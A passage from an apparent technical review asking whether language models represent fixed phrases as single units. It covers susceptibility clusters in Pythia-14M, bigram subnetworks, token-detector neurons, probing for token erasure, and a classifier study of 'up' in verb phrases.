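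If two tokens follow their contexts for the same reasons, the two predictions have similar coefficients and therefore similar vectors. Gordon and colleagues propose that a cluster forms when many predictions share one dominant mode and the model responds strongly to it.

They illustrate this with three hypothetical, equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either is equally likely to follow the third. This language has two modes, one that covers both continuations (strength 0.71) and one that contrasts them (strength 0.58). The third context has no weight in the contrasting mode. As one would expect from this example, Pythia-14M has one cluster for new lines after a full stop and several others for capitalised words.

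In the simplified language where "United" always precedes "States", and both "based" and "depends" always precede "on", the equation gives "United States" a coefficient of 1/√0.01 = 10 for its own mode. The phrase involves no other mode because it is an absolute bigram. "Based on" and "depends on" share a mode, for which each has a coefficient of 1/√0.05 ≈ 4.5. The two phrases also have coefficients of opposite sign for a combination that contrasts "based" with "depends" as contexts for "on".

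If the model's losses on the two phrases always rise and fall together, its response to that contrast is zero, so the phrases have identical vectors and belong to the same cluster. The phrases can form separate clusters if the losses vary independently, because their vectors then differ.

Pythia-14M has a cluster that consists of "on" after "based", and a different, much larger cluster that contains prepositions such as "to", "on" and "by" after other passive and descriptive phrases. If these descriptions of the clusters are accurate, disturbing the model affects "based on" differently from most other phrases that end in "on", even though "on" is the likely next token in all of them.

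The equation is exact, but the claim that clusters correspond to modes remains a conjecture until the modes of long contexts are known. Thirty-two numbers also can't separate thousands of modes. Two predictions may have similar vectors by coincidence, or because the model hasn't learned the pattern that distinguishes them.

### The phrase clusters

Gordon and colleagues define a phrase cluster as a cluster in which almost all members have the same last token and the contexts end in the same token or tokens. Their table of phrases has 22 rows and covers 23 clusters, since "associated with" has two. They say the table lists every phrase cluster, but in their complete list of 510 clusters they label 17 more as "Bigrams".

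| Group | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Fixed idioms | United States, based on, associated with, such as, in order, a lot, of these, the following, a new |
| Conversational | Thank you, I think, I have, to do |
| Mathematics problems | derivative of, Let … be, Collect the terms, In base, How many |
| Ending in "the" | that the, to the, is the, be the |
| Only in the complete list | to be, the same, the nearest, for example, as well as, is to, Let a, e.g., i.e., U.S., U.S. Pat |

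The 17 extra clusters include second clusters for "United States", "that the", "to the" and "is the", and two each for "for example" and "U.S." In the complete list, 36 of the 510 clusters (7%) are labeled "Bigrams". Four phrases from the shorter table have other labels. For example, "such as" is labeled as grammar and one cluster of "to the" as code. Including them brings the total to 40, or 8%.

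These percentages depend more on the labels than on the definition. One cluster consists of "://" after "http" or "https", and another of "x" after "0" in computer code. Gordon and colleagues class both as code, though they fit the definition as well as "United States" does. Meanwhile, 11 of the 40 phrase clusters come from the mathematics problems, which a program generated from templates, so they reflect that program's wording more than English in general.

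The definition doesn't require the "highly deterministic" continuations that the table's caption mentions, and many of the endings are far from certain when the phrase is taken alone. Word counts from the web show this for "a new", "a lot" and "in order". The list also shows it for phrases that share a first word. "To do", "to be" and "to the" all have clusters, but at most one token can have a probability above one half after "to", so at least two of these three endings do not. The same reasoning applies to "I think" and "I have", and to "the same", "the following" and "the nearest".

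A longer context can make these endings much more predictable. When a problem asks for a number rounded "to the nearest" integer, "the" is close to certain after "to". One of the two clusters for "to the" comes from such problems, and the other comes from technical and legal documents, where a wide range of words could follow "to". The predictability of "be" also varies among the 30 sampled members of the "to be" cluster. One reads "it is better to be called names", where many other verbs could have followed "better to".

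Gordon and colleagues could settle this by reporting the average probability that Pythia-14M gives to the last token in each cluster. The clusters alone show that the model's predictions of "be" after "to" respond alike, but not that the model gives "be" a high probability there.

The minimum cluster size also favours common phrases over fixed ones. A cluster needs at least 20 members out of 780,000 predictions, so a phrase spread evenly over all 13 parts must account for about one prediction in 39,000. A rarer phrase can't have a cluster even if its ending is certain. A phrase that occurs in only one part must account for one in 3,000 of that part's predictions, which is easy for a template such as "Collect the terms" and hard for most names.

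### A lookup table would produce phrase clusters too

A phrase cluster is weak evidence that a model treats the phrase as a single unit, as a much simpler model than Pythia-14M shows. Suppose a model is only a table with one adjustable number for each pair of tokens. It predicts the next token by looking up the current one, so it cannot use anything earlier in the text.

In this model, every occurrence of "States" after "United" uses the same entries in the table, so any change to the parameters changes the loss on all of them equally. Their susceptibilities are therefore identical for every component, however the researcher divides the table. If the sample contains more than 45 occurrences, the nearest neighbours of each one can all be other occurrences, and the phrase forms an almost perfectly separate cluster.

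The same is true of "a new", "of the" and every other common pair of tokens. The table stores "new" after "a" the same way it stores "States" after "United", with no special entry or process for fixed phrases. Yet the clustering method would find a cluster for each pair, and the resulting list would mix fixed expressions with loose but common pairs, much like the list from Pythia-14M. One would expect phrase clusters from any model that relies heavily on the previous token.

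Pythia-14M is more than a lookup table, because the clusters for asterisks and quotation marks depend on more than one previous token. The phrase clusters also suggest that the model responds differently to the same two tokens in different documents, which a table could not do. Seven phrases have two clusters each, and the description of one "United States" cluster mentions legal and encyclopedic text.

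If that split is real, it is evidence against the model treating "United States" as a single unit, because the model's response depends on the kind of text around the phrase. But the split could be a side effect of the search, which starts from random points and removes each group as soon as it finds one. The search could remove part of a uniform group first and later find the rest as a second cluster. Comparing the average vectors of the two clusters would show how different they are.

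Even the weakest reading of "atomic" requires evidence of a component that responds to "States" after "United" and to little else. The susceptibility vectors contain a value for each component, so they could suggest candidates. Gordon and colleagues don't report which components distinguish the phrase clusters, and any candidates would still need a direct test because susceptibility correlates only weakly with the effect of removing a head.

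Ji and colleagues give another reason for such tests. They compared a related measure, which estimates how tightly the data constrain a component's parameters, with the effect of switching that component off. The two rankings of Pythia-1B's components had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), an earlier study that follows susceptibilities through training, treats this kind of analysis as complementary to the study of individual mechanisms. Researchers can use susceptibilities to find an interesting structure, then examine it more closely. On that view, the phrase clusters are places to look for mechanisms dedicated to particular phrases.

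### The vector at "States"

Even a perfect cluster of phrases would not settle whether the model represents each phrase as a single unit. The susceptibility for "United States" measures the loss on a prediction the model makes at "United", so it is unaffected by what the model computes at "States".

"U.S. Pat", an abbreviation in patent citations, has clusters for "S" after "U.", for the full stop after "U.S" and for "Pat" after "U.S." The method assigns a separate vector to every token in any model, so even a model that represented "U.S." as a whole could produce these clusters. They therefore don't show that the model handles the abbreviation piece by piece.

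Gordon and colleagues examined the vector for the last token itself in only one of their checks. They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of active directions. Each direction is a feature, and many features correspond to recognisable patterns in text. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used ones made for Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features in each of three layers.

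A feature counted as active in a member of a cluster if its activation at the last token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of activations in a surrounding window of about 60 tokens. It matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the members tested, up to 30 per cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature. The matches are fairly specific, since most of these features were active in less than 5% of the members of other, randomly chosen clusters.

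Of the 36 phrase clusters, labeled "Bigrams", 31 (86%) have a match, which is above average. This doesn't show that Pythia-70M represents phrases as wholes, because the test is much easier for clusters with a single last token. A feature that responds to every occurrence of "States" would match the "United States" cluster perfectly, and it would rarely be active in other clusters because few of them contain the word. To show that a feature represents the phrase, researchers would have to check that it stays inactive in "member states" or "the Papal States".

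At least two of the matching features are not specific to one phrase. One matches "on" in "based on" and "including" after a comma, so it can't be a representation of "based on". Another matches "the" in "that the", in "to the" and at the start of a line, so it probably responds to the word "the" in several settings. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features are usually active at once while each prediction belongs to at most one cluster.

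### Larger models and random noise

The clusters also seem to exist in larger models. Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the same 780,000 predictions in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and measured how tightly connected the original 510 clusters remained in the new graphs. In every model, the clusters had a conductance well below 1, while random groups of predictions had a conductance close to 1.

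When the researchers searched for clusters from scratch, they found fewer in the larger models. The total fell to 358 with 31 million parameters and 254 with 70 million, then rose to 311 with 160 million. The two largest models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, had 241 and 249. The vectors also grew from 32 susceptibilities per prediction in Pythia-14M to 410 in the two largest models.

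The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the smaller totals: sampling is harder with more parameters, distances between longer vectors are noisier, and larger models respond to more modes, which could blur the boundaries. Most of the clusters they found had also appeared in Pythia-14M. The results therefore don't show whether larger models treat more phrases as units, fewer, or none.

The survival of the original clusters is also weak evidence about how models treat phrases. All members of a phrase cluster share their last two tokens, so their predictions should remain similar in any model that uses the previous token, including the lookup table. It would be more informative to test whether the clusters for "United States" and "based on" hold together better than those for "a new" and "to the" as models grow, but the paper plots all 510 clusters together without identifying the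 phrases.

The researchers also tested whether the loss matters by setting nβ to zero, so that the sampler added random noise to the parameters without favouring versions with a low loss. This method found 288 clusters, which were smaller than the standard method's, with an average of 567 members, and had less varied last tokens. It also failed to separate opening quotation marks from closing ones, which the standard method does.

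Gordon and colleagues don't say how many of the 288 are phrase clusters. Many could be, because the simpler method tends to produce clusters with little variety, and a phrase cluster has only one last token. If "United States" and "based on" still had clusters of their own, the phrase findings would not depend on the more refined sampling the paper's theory requires.

A follow-up method could test the suggestion about atomic units experimentally. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the analysis by using susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data that should produce a desired change inside the model. In the simplest case, the change targets a single pattern in the table of susceptibilities. Researchers could try to weaken the model's response to "United States" and then test "United Kingdom", "based on" and "a new". If only the response to "United States" changed, that would be evidence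 of a separate mechanism for predicting the phrase, which the clusters alone can't provide.

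## Model components that predict a phrase's last token

Researchers have found a small subnetwork, individual neurons and attention heads that predict the next token from the previous one or few tokens. None is known to be specific to a single fixed phrase. Removing the subnetwork damages the model's predictions in general, and most of the neurons and heads help predict several phrases each.

### Searching for a bigram subnetwork

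In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen looked for a minimal part of a model that can predict the next token from the current token alone. They define a bigram subnetwork as a set of parameters that reproduces the bigram probabilities of ordinary text when every other parameter is set to zero. Given "United", an ideal subnetwork would assign each possible next token the probability that it follows "United" in ordinary text.

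A model with 800 million parameters has far too many subsets to try, so the researchers trained a mask instead:

1. Freeze the model's parameters. Give each one an extra number m and multiply the parameter by sigmoid(m), a value between 0 (off) and 1 (on). Every value starts at 0.5.
2. Run the masked model on web text and calculate

   loss = cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's probabilities) + λ × average mask value

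The cross-entropy falls as the masked model's predictions approach the bigram probabilities. The other term adds a penalty for every parameter that stays on, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Training adjusts the numbers m to lower the loss and makes the sigmoid steeper at each step, so that the mask values move towards 0 or 1. It stops when almost no values remain in between, usually after 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and the mask values are then rounded.

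To check the match, Chang and Bergen compared the loss on each token under the subnetwork with the loss under plain bigram counts. The best subnetworks had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 in all eight models they tested. The full models had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.74, because they also use earlier context. The match stopped improving at about 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the model, and much smaller subnetworks did nearly as well:

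| Model | Parameters kept | Share of maskable parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 |
| Pythia-1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 |

The smallest percentages are a little misleading because the mask leaves intact the two tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. In Pythia-1B, these hold about 206 million additional parameters.

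The first MLP layer holds more of the subnetwork's parameters than any other layer. In Pythia-1B, 82% of them are in MLP layers and 18% in attention layers, which makes sense because predicting from the current token alone doesn't require information from earlier tokens. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, found a similar split in a controlled artificial task, where feedforward layers tended to learn bigrams, while attention layers used information from the context.

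Pythia-14M wasn't among the models tested. Its embedding and unembedding matrices take up about 12.9 million of its 14 million parameters, which leaves roughly 1.2 million for all six layers, fewer than the subnetwork in Pythia-1B uses. If Pythia-14M needs a similar number of parameters to predict the next token from the current one, this task may take up a large part of its layers.

### From "United" to "States", step by step

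The path from "United" to "States" through such a subnetwork is short. The example below uses invented scores and includes only four of the possible next tokens.

1. The residual stream starts as the stored vector for "United". Suppose that this vector, compared directly with the output table, would give a score of 4 to "United" itself and 0 to the other three tokens.
2. The first attention layer changes little.
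3. Each neuron in the first MLP layer compares the stream with a pattern of its own. If they match, the neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the match. The neurons that match "United" add vectors that favour "States", "Kingdom" and "Nations" and count against "United".
4. Most parameters in the later layers are zero, so the stream passes through them with little change.
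5. The output table gives each token a score for how well its vector matches the stream. The model raises e to the power of each score and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Next token | Score at the start | Added by first MLP layer | Final score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0 | +6.0 | 6.0 | 80% |
| Kingdom | 0 | +4.3 | 4.3 | 15% |
| Nations | 0 | +3.3 | 3.3 | 5% |
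| United | 4.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 | 0.03% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. "States" leads "Kingdom" by 1.7, which makes it e^1.7 ≈ 5.5 times as likely. After "a", the same five steps would give similar scores to thousands of words, so none would get a high probability. The same steps can therefore produce both predictable and unpredictable endings.

Chang and Bergen measured the change in the first layer by fitting one linear map from each layer's vectors to the starting vectors and another to the final vectors. The typical rotation angle of these maps indicates how far a layer is from representing the current token or the next one. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the angle to the starting vectors from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the angle to the final vectors from 71 to 46 degrees. The subnetwork in Pythia-160M produced a similar rotation by itself,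 while a random subnetwork of the same size rotated the vectors far less.

Some individual neurons carry out the third step. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They found neurons that activate when one of a few tokens appears, usually variants of a single word, and almost never otherwise. The largest model has 5,351 of these token detectors. One responds to "weather" by raising the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowering the score of "weather". More than 80% of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them.

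Token detectors are the closest these studies come to finding components dedicated to particular phrases, but each detector is specific to the first word, not the whole phrase. The "weather" neuron helps predict the second word of both "weather patterns" and "weather conditions", and a neuron for "school" favours "girl", "boy" and "district". A detector for "Hong" would in effect be a detector for "Hong Kong", because so little else follows "Hong". Pairs like this are poor test cases, since a general mechanism that works one word at a time would look exactly like a store of phrases.

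Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to particular bigrams and trigrams. A neuron that activates at "States" only after "United" can't help predict "States", because the model has already read that word, but it may help represent the country.

### Removing the subnetwork

A close match to bigram probabilities doesn't prove that a trained model uses the subnetwork, because the search can succeed even where training has left nothing to find. Chang and Bergen ran it on several altered versions of Pythia-1B, with no charge for keeping parameters on:

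| What the search had to work with | Correlation with bigrams |
|---|---|
| The trained model | 0.987 |
| Random layers, trained token tables | 0.986 |
| Random layers and random token tables | 0.896 |
| Trained token tables, no layers | 0.628 |

With trained token tables, random layers worked almost as well as trained ones. Much of the information that "States" follows "United" may therefore be stored in the two words' vectors, and the layers may be needed mainly to convert one vector into the other.

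Removing the bigram subnetwork provides better evidence. When the researchers set only its parameters to zero, the model's average loss rose sharply. The damage was similar to that from removing an "optimal" subnetwork, a slightly larger set of parameters selected to imitate the full model as closely as possible. Removing the same number of random parameters, distributed across the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. GPT-2 large still wrote fluent sentences after the random removal, but produced only line breaks without its bigram subnetwork.

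The bigram and optimal subnetworks also overlap. In Pythia-1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork's parameters are in the optimal subnetwork, about 15 times as many as expected by chance. The model evidently depends on these parameters, although *Bigram Subnetworks* does not establish whether other sets could serve the same function.

The bigram subnetwork of Pythia-1B can also generate text on its own, such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time". Each word plausibly follows the one before it, but the text doesn't make sense as a whole because the subnetwork doesn't use any earlier words.

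The removal experiment damages the model too much to show how it handles fixed phrases. A model that writes only line breaks fails on both "United States" and "a new", so we can't tell whether it used separate components for either phrase. Chang and Bergen also reported the loss averaged over ordinary text, not for particular pairs, so their results can't show whether the loss rose more for predictable endings than for others.

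### Attention heads that memorise longer phrases

A bigram subnetwork can't complete "Chamber of Commerce", because "of" alone provides almost no information about the next token. The model also has to use "Chamber", and only attention can bring that information forward. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies how heads do this in a transformer with two layers of eight heads each. Because the model has no MLP layers, any memorised phrases that depend on more than the current token must involve the heads.

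To find out what an attention head does, the researchers replaced its output with its average output and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a sample of training text. They sorted these predictions into types, such as closing a bracket, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text, or completing a common n-gram.

Eleven of the 16 heads dealt mainly with common sequences, including three that specialised in brackets and similar pairs. One first-layer head affected set phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce", "plenty of room" and "went to college". A second-layer head affected "Associated Press" and other language from news reports, and another affected "first-ever" and "years ago".

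Each of these heads specialises in a large and mixed collection of phrases. The head that affects "Chamber of Commerce" also affects "by email" and "prevented from doing", whose endings are much less certain. Wang and colleagues describe many of this head's most affected tokens as prepositions inside set phrases, so in "Chamber of Commerce" it may help predict "of" rather than the last word. The method also keeps only the worst-affected predictions, which makes any head look more specialised than it is.

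The head that handles a phrase can also change during training. Early on, the first-layer head that affects "Chamber of Commerce" also handled "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head handled "years ago", and the first-layer head helped with "ago" only at the end of longer words such as "Santiago" and "archipelago". Larger models have MLP layers that can store such sequences instead, so this model's arrangement may not carry over to them.

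### How much of a model's behaviour n-grams can describe

Short sequences account for many predictions even in models that don't store them in any identifiable component. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories and tried to describe each of its predictions with a counting rule. A rule takes up to seven preceding tokens and, for each one, either keeps it, drops it or lets any token stand in its place. It then predicts from the training text:

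P(next token) = count(matching context followed by that token) ÷ count(matching context)

For "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows exactly these words, while another counts what follows "the", any word and "dog". There are 378 different rules, and Nguyen selected the one whose probabilities came closest to the model's for each prediction. The selected rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token this often:

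| Tokens of context allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top prediction | 30% | 45% | 54% | 69% | 78% |

A different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79%. The figure was 68% for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. The current token alone thus accounts for less than a third of the top predictions, even in children's stories. A bigram subnetwork can therefore be essential to a model but account for only a small part of its predictions.

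The higher figures overstate how well the rules match the model's predictions, because Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's answer. A fixed procedure that always uses the longest context found in the training text agreed with the model only 57% of the time. Nguyen therefore says the rules describe the model's predictions but do not explain them.

The rules work best where models trained on the same stories in different orders make similar predictions. Models can agree even where the next word is hard to predict, so this result is not specifically about fixed phrases. A counting rule fits well both when five models all give "States" a high probability after "United" and when they agree that thousands of words are possible after "a".

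### Single tokens first, then pairs, then longer sequences

Models learn these statistics in a regular order. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers and two LSTMs, an older type of network, and checked their predictions at about 200 points in training. At first, all four models moved towards predicting every token at its overall frequency, whatever the context. This made some predictions worse than random guessing. For example, the probability of "lollipop" fell because it is rarer than the average word. The models then moved towards bigram probabilities, and later away from them as they learned to use more context.

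In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended the comparison to sequences of five words. They tested 1,418 saved versions of models, including Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and models with two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In all the models, the correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by those for pairs, triples and longer sequences in turn.

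The smaller models' predictions remained closer to those based on short sequences at the end of training, perhaps because these models have less capacity for anything else. This gives an ordinary explanation for the phrase clusters in Pythia-14M, which is the smallest Pythia model and so probably relies heavily on the last word or two for all its predictions.

Larger models keep their bigram subnetworks after they learn longer sequences. In Pythia-1B, the subnetwork peaked more than 2,000 training steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigram probabilities, and it was still there at the end of training. It was less compact by then, since half a million parameters gave a correlation of 0.949 at the peak but only 0.919 in the finished model.

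None of the stages in this sequence is specific to fixed phrases, but the curves are averages over many words and could hide differences between word pairs. Frequency is the most likely source of such differences. Chang and Bergen found that a word's frequency accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how early a model learned it. If pairs behave like single words, a model should learn "of the" long before "Hong Kong", even though the second word of "Hong Kong" is much easier to predict.

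### Predictable and unpredictable pairs have not been compared

These studies have found a general mechanism for local prediction, but none directly compares bigrams that have predictable endings with bigrams that don't. The mask that defines a bigram subnetwork is trained on the pairs that occur in web text, from "United States" to "a new", and the same set of parameters has to handle them all. Pythia's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs, or roughly 1,800 for each parameter that the subnetwork in Pythia-1B keeps. Most of those pairs never occur, and the token tables also contribute to the predictions, but the subnetwork clearly has too few parameters to give every pair its own.

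A general route could still contain parts that matter only for certain phrases. To find them, an experimenter could remove a component and compare the damage to "United States" with the damage to "a new". The obvious version of this test would give a misleading answer, however. Suppose that the removal erases everything the model knows about the previous token, so that it falls back on overall word frequencies. The loss on a pair xy, measured in bits, then rises by

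log₂ P(y|x) − log₂ P(y) = PMI

In the imaginary 10-million-word corpus, this is 11.5 bits for "United States" and 4.0 bits for "a new". The removal erased the same kind of information for both phrases, but "United States" would seem to depend on the component almost three times as much because its ending is more predictable. Evidence of special treatment would have to be damage that PMI doesn't predict, found across many pairs of similar frequency.

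Chang and Bergen's method offers another test. A researcher could train the mask on text, leaving out every prediction after "United", then give the resulting subnetwork "United". If "States" were still the top prediction, the parameters that handle other pairs would be enough for this one too. If the subnetwork failed, but one trained without predictions after "a" could still predict what follows "a", that would be the first sign of a separate mechanism for the fixed phrase.

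## What probes find at the last token of a phrase

Researchers have mostly used probes to study what the residual stream holds after a model has read "States". The evidence on clusters and components concerns an earlier step, when the model is still at "United" and "States" becomes likely. The probing studies test whether a probe that identifies tokens does worse at the end of a familiar phrase. If a representation of the whole phrase has replaced those of its tokens, the tokens should be harder to identify.

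### Names lose their parts

In 2024, Feucht and colleagues tested whether the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" still contains information about "Star" in Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For every layer, they trained five linear probes to identify nearby tokens, one each for the current token, the three before it and the next one. Each probe had to pick the right token from the model's whole vocabulary, about 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b and 128,000 in Llama-3-8b. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text from the Pile.

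Feucht and colleagues then applied the probes to short factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", keeping only those that the model completed correctly. This left 5,063 statements for Llama-2-7b. On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and previous tokens fell gradually from layer to layer. At the last token of a name, it dropped sharply in the early layers. The researchers call this token erasure.

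The effect is specific to the ends of sequences that the model has to put together from several tokens. It was weak or absent at the first and middle tokens of the same names, and absent at single-token names, where the probes identified the previous token almost every time. It also appeared at the ends of names in Wikipedia articles and of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "intermittent".

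Feucht and colleagues also considered whether the probes had seen too few names in training. If so, the first and middle tokens of names should have been hard to read too, but they were not. Names were also about as rare in the probes' training text as the other test sequences.

They interpret erasure as a sign that the model overwrites the tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. But the vector at "Wars" may still encode "Star", only in different directions than usual. The probes would miss this because they learned from ordinary text how a vector usually encodes its neighbours. New probes trained only on the last tokens of names could test this. If they also failed, erasure would be the better explanation.

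### A score for erasure

To find out which sequences a model treats this way, Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score. Let δ(t, i) be the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] ÷ (2n + 1)

For each position t in the sequence, the sum covers the two tokens before t (i = −1 and −2). A drop for one of these tokens counts as positive if the token is inside the sequence and negative if it comes before the sequence. The first term adds to the total if the last token also becomes harder to identify from its own vector.

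Here is the calculation for "United States" in the text "in the United States", with invented probabilities:

| Vector at | Token to identify | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | States | 0.95 | 0.35 | +0.60 |
| States | United | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 |
| States | the | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| United | the | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| United | in | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

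The contributions add up to 1.00, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.20. The negative terms serve to identify the right boundaries. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If the vector at "g" loses its trace of "Cal", that lowers the score of the fragment "g, ary" but raises the score of the full name.

The negative terms can also raise a sequence's score, because the drops they subtract are themselves negative when the probes become better at identifying the tokens before the sequence. Without such gains, a sequence of n tokens can score at most (2n − 2)/(2n + 1), which is 0.40 for two tokens and 0.57 for three. Nine of the ten highest-scoring sequences that Feucht and colleagues list for Llama-2-7b on the Pile exceed this limit, including the two-token word "storm", which scores 0.72.

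Under the printed formula, more than 40% of the score for "storm" must come from earlier tokens that became easier for the probes to read. This can happen if attention layers after layer 1 are still copying those tokens in. A high score can therefore reflect tokens becoming easier to read as well as a sequence losing its parts.

### The vocabulary that the score recovers

Feucht and colleagues used the score to extract what they call a model's implicit vocabulary. They scored every token sequence in a document, then repeatedly chose the highest-scoring sequence that didn't overlap with those already chosen, until they had covered the whole document. The vocabulary consists of the chosen sequences that have at least two tokens and appear more than once in the collection.

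This method produced 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b from 500 Wikipedia articles. There is no official list to compare them with, so Feucht and colleagues counted how many were multi-token words or names. The share was 44.9% for Llama-2-7b and 5% for Llama-3-8b. On the Pile, the shares were 30% and 3%, respectively.

The method also misses nearly all of the multi-token words in the articles, recovering 1.6% of them for Llama-2-7b and 0.1% for Llama-3-8b. When Feucht and colleagues compared layer 1 with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of layer 9, recall for Llama-2-7b fell to 0.2% or 0.3%.

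Some of the highest-scoring entries for Llama-2-7b are plausible units, including "Mediterranean", "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". Others have the wrong boundaries ("enn State") or don't look like units ("the Park").

Llama-3-8b has a larger vocabulary, so it splits fewer words, and its list contains longer stretches of text. The list includes "Royal Navy" and "Atlantic City", but also "its population was", "may refer to:" and "an unincorpor", presumably the start of "an unincorporated community". The last three are stock phrases from Wikipedia, as is "External links", which appears 69 times. The list could mean that Llama-3-8b treats frequent phrases as units even when their meaning is ordinary. It could also mean that the score doesn't work well for this model, since so few of the results are recognisable words or names.

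"United States" and "based on" aren't among the top 50 entries published for either model on either collection. Their absence is only weak evidence that the models don't treat them as units, since a method that finds so few known words and names will miss many other units. Feucht and colleagues also didn't test whether erasure depends on how predictable a phrase's last token is. The pieces of "intermittent" and the words of "Star Wars" may lose their separate identities because the whole is frequent, because its last token is predictable, or because it means something that its parts don't.

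### How people hear "up" in "pick up"

Psycholinguists ask whether people retrieve a familiar phrase from memory as a whole or put it together each time. *The processing of multi-word expressions* (Siyanova-Chanturia and Sonbul, 2025) summarises research in which people process fixed expressions faster than control phrases, but speed alone can't show that they retrieve those expressions whole, as Siyanova argued in 2015.

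*Can prediction and retrodiction explain whether frequent multi-word phrases are accessed 'precompiled'* (Onnis and Huettig, 2021) examines an alternative to storage, that people process familiar phrases quickly because the words predict each other. It compares earlier evidence for stored phrases with corpus data. Both forward and backward predictability appeared to have an important influence on how people process phrases, so an effect of phrase frequency need not come from storage.

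In 2009, Vsevolod Kapatsinski and colleagues tested how easily people notice part of a phrase by asking listeners to respond whenever they heard "up", either inside a word or after a verb. According to Houghton and colleagues, listeners responded faster to "up" in phrases of medium frequency than in rare ones, but slowed down again for the most frequent phrases. In a 2025 dissertation, Houghton found the same pattern for phrases in which "up" is likely after the verb.

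Prediction alone doesn't easily explain the slowdown, because a word that listeners expect should be easier to notice. But if they store a phrase like "pick up" as a whole, they may recognise the phrase before they notice the "up" in it.

Pronunciation could also cause the slowdown, because speakers shorten words in very familiar phrases. For example, a 1999 study found that "don't" is more reduced in "I don't know" than in "I don't go". The study interprets this as evidence that speakers store the phrase, but a weakly pronounced "up" would also be harder to hear. Written text doesn't have this problem, so a language model is a useful comparison.

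### A classifier for "up"

Houghton and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, in the most direct test so far of whether predictability changes how a model represents a phrase. They used OLMo-3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained three smaller models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The smaller models learned from 150 million tokens, which is closer than OLMo's training data to the roughly 350 million words a person has experienced by college age.

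The experiment had four steps:

1. Collect 1,000 sentences from web text in which "up" is a preposition and doesn't follow a verb. Record the model's vector at "up" in every layer.
2. Record the vectors at 1,000 other words from the same sentences, and train a classifier for each layer to tell the two groups apart.
3. Apply the classifier to "up" in phrases that consist of a verb and "up", with as many as 20 sentences per phrase. There were 4,081 different phrases for OLMo-3 7B and 1,039 for the small models.
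4. Fit a statistical model that relates the classifier's output to the phrase's frequency and its predictability, measured as the log-odds of "up" after the verb.

The output is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that the vector belongs to "up". A logit of 0 means even odds, and higher values mean the vector looks more like the preposition. Both predictors are on the same scale, so each effect in the table is the change in the logit when a phrase is one standard deviation more frequent or more predictable. The results are for the final layer.

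| Model | Average logit | Effect of frequency | Effect of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 8.25 | −1.00 | −2.72 |
| 1.3 billion | 8.21 | −0.74 | −0.14 |
| 350 million | 6.46 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| 125 million | 7.13 | −0.42 | −0.20 |

In every model, "up" looks less like the preposition in phrases that are frequent or have a predictable ending. All eight effects are negative, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. The analysis can separate frequency from predictability because the two are only moderately correlated in the test phrases (0.34 for OLMo-3 7B). Predictability has the stronger effect in OLMo-3 7B, while frequency has the stronger effect in the small models.

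The size of a logit also depends on how the classifier was trained, so −2.72 in one model isn't strictly comparable with −0.20 in another. Correlations avoid this problem and show the same contrast. Predictability correlates with the logit at −0.54 in OLMo-3 7B, but only at −0.10 to −0.16 in the small models. Houghton and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to predictability grows with scale. But the trend doesn't appear within the small models, and OLMo-3 7B also learned from far more text, so its size may not be the reason.

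### "Up" remains easy to recover

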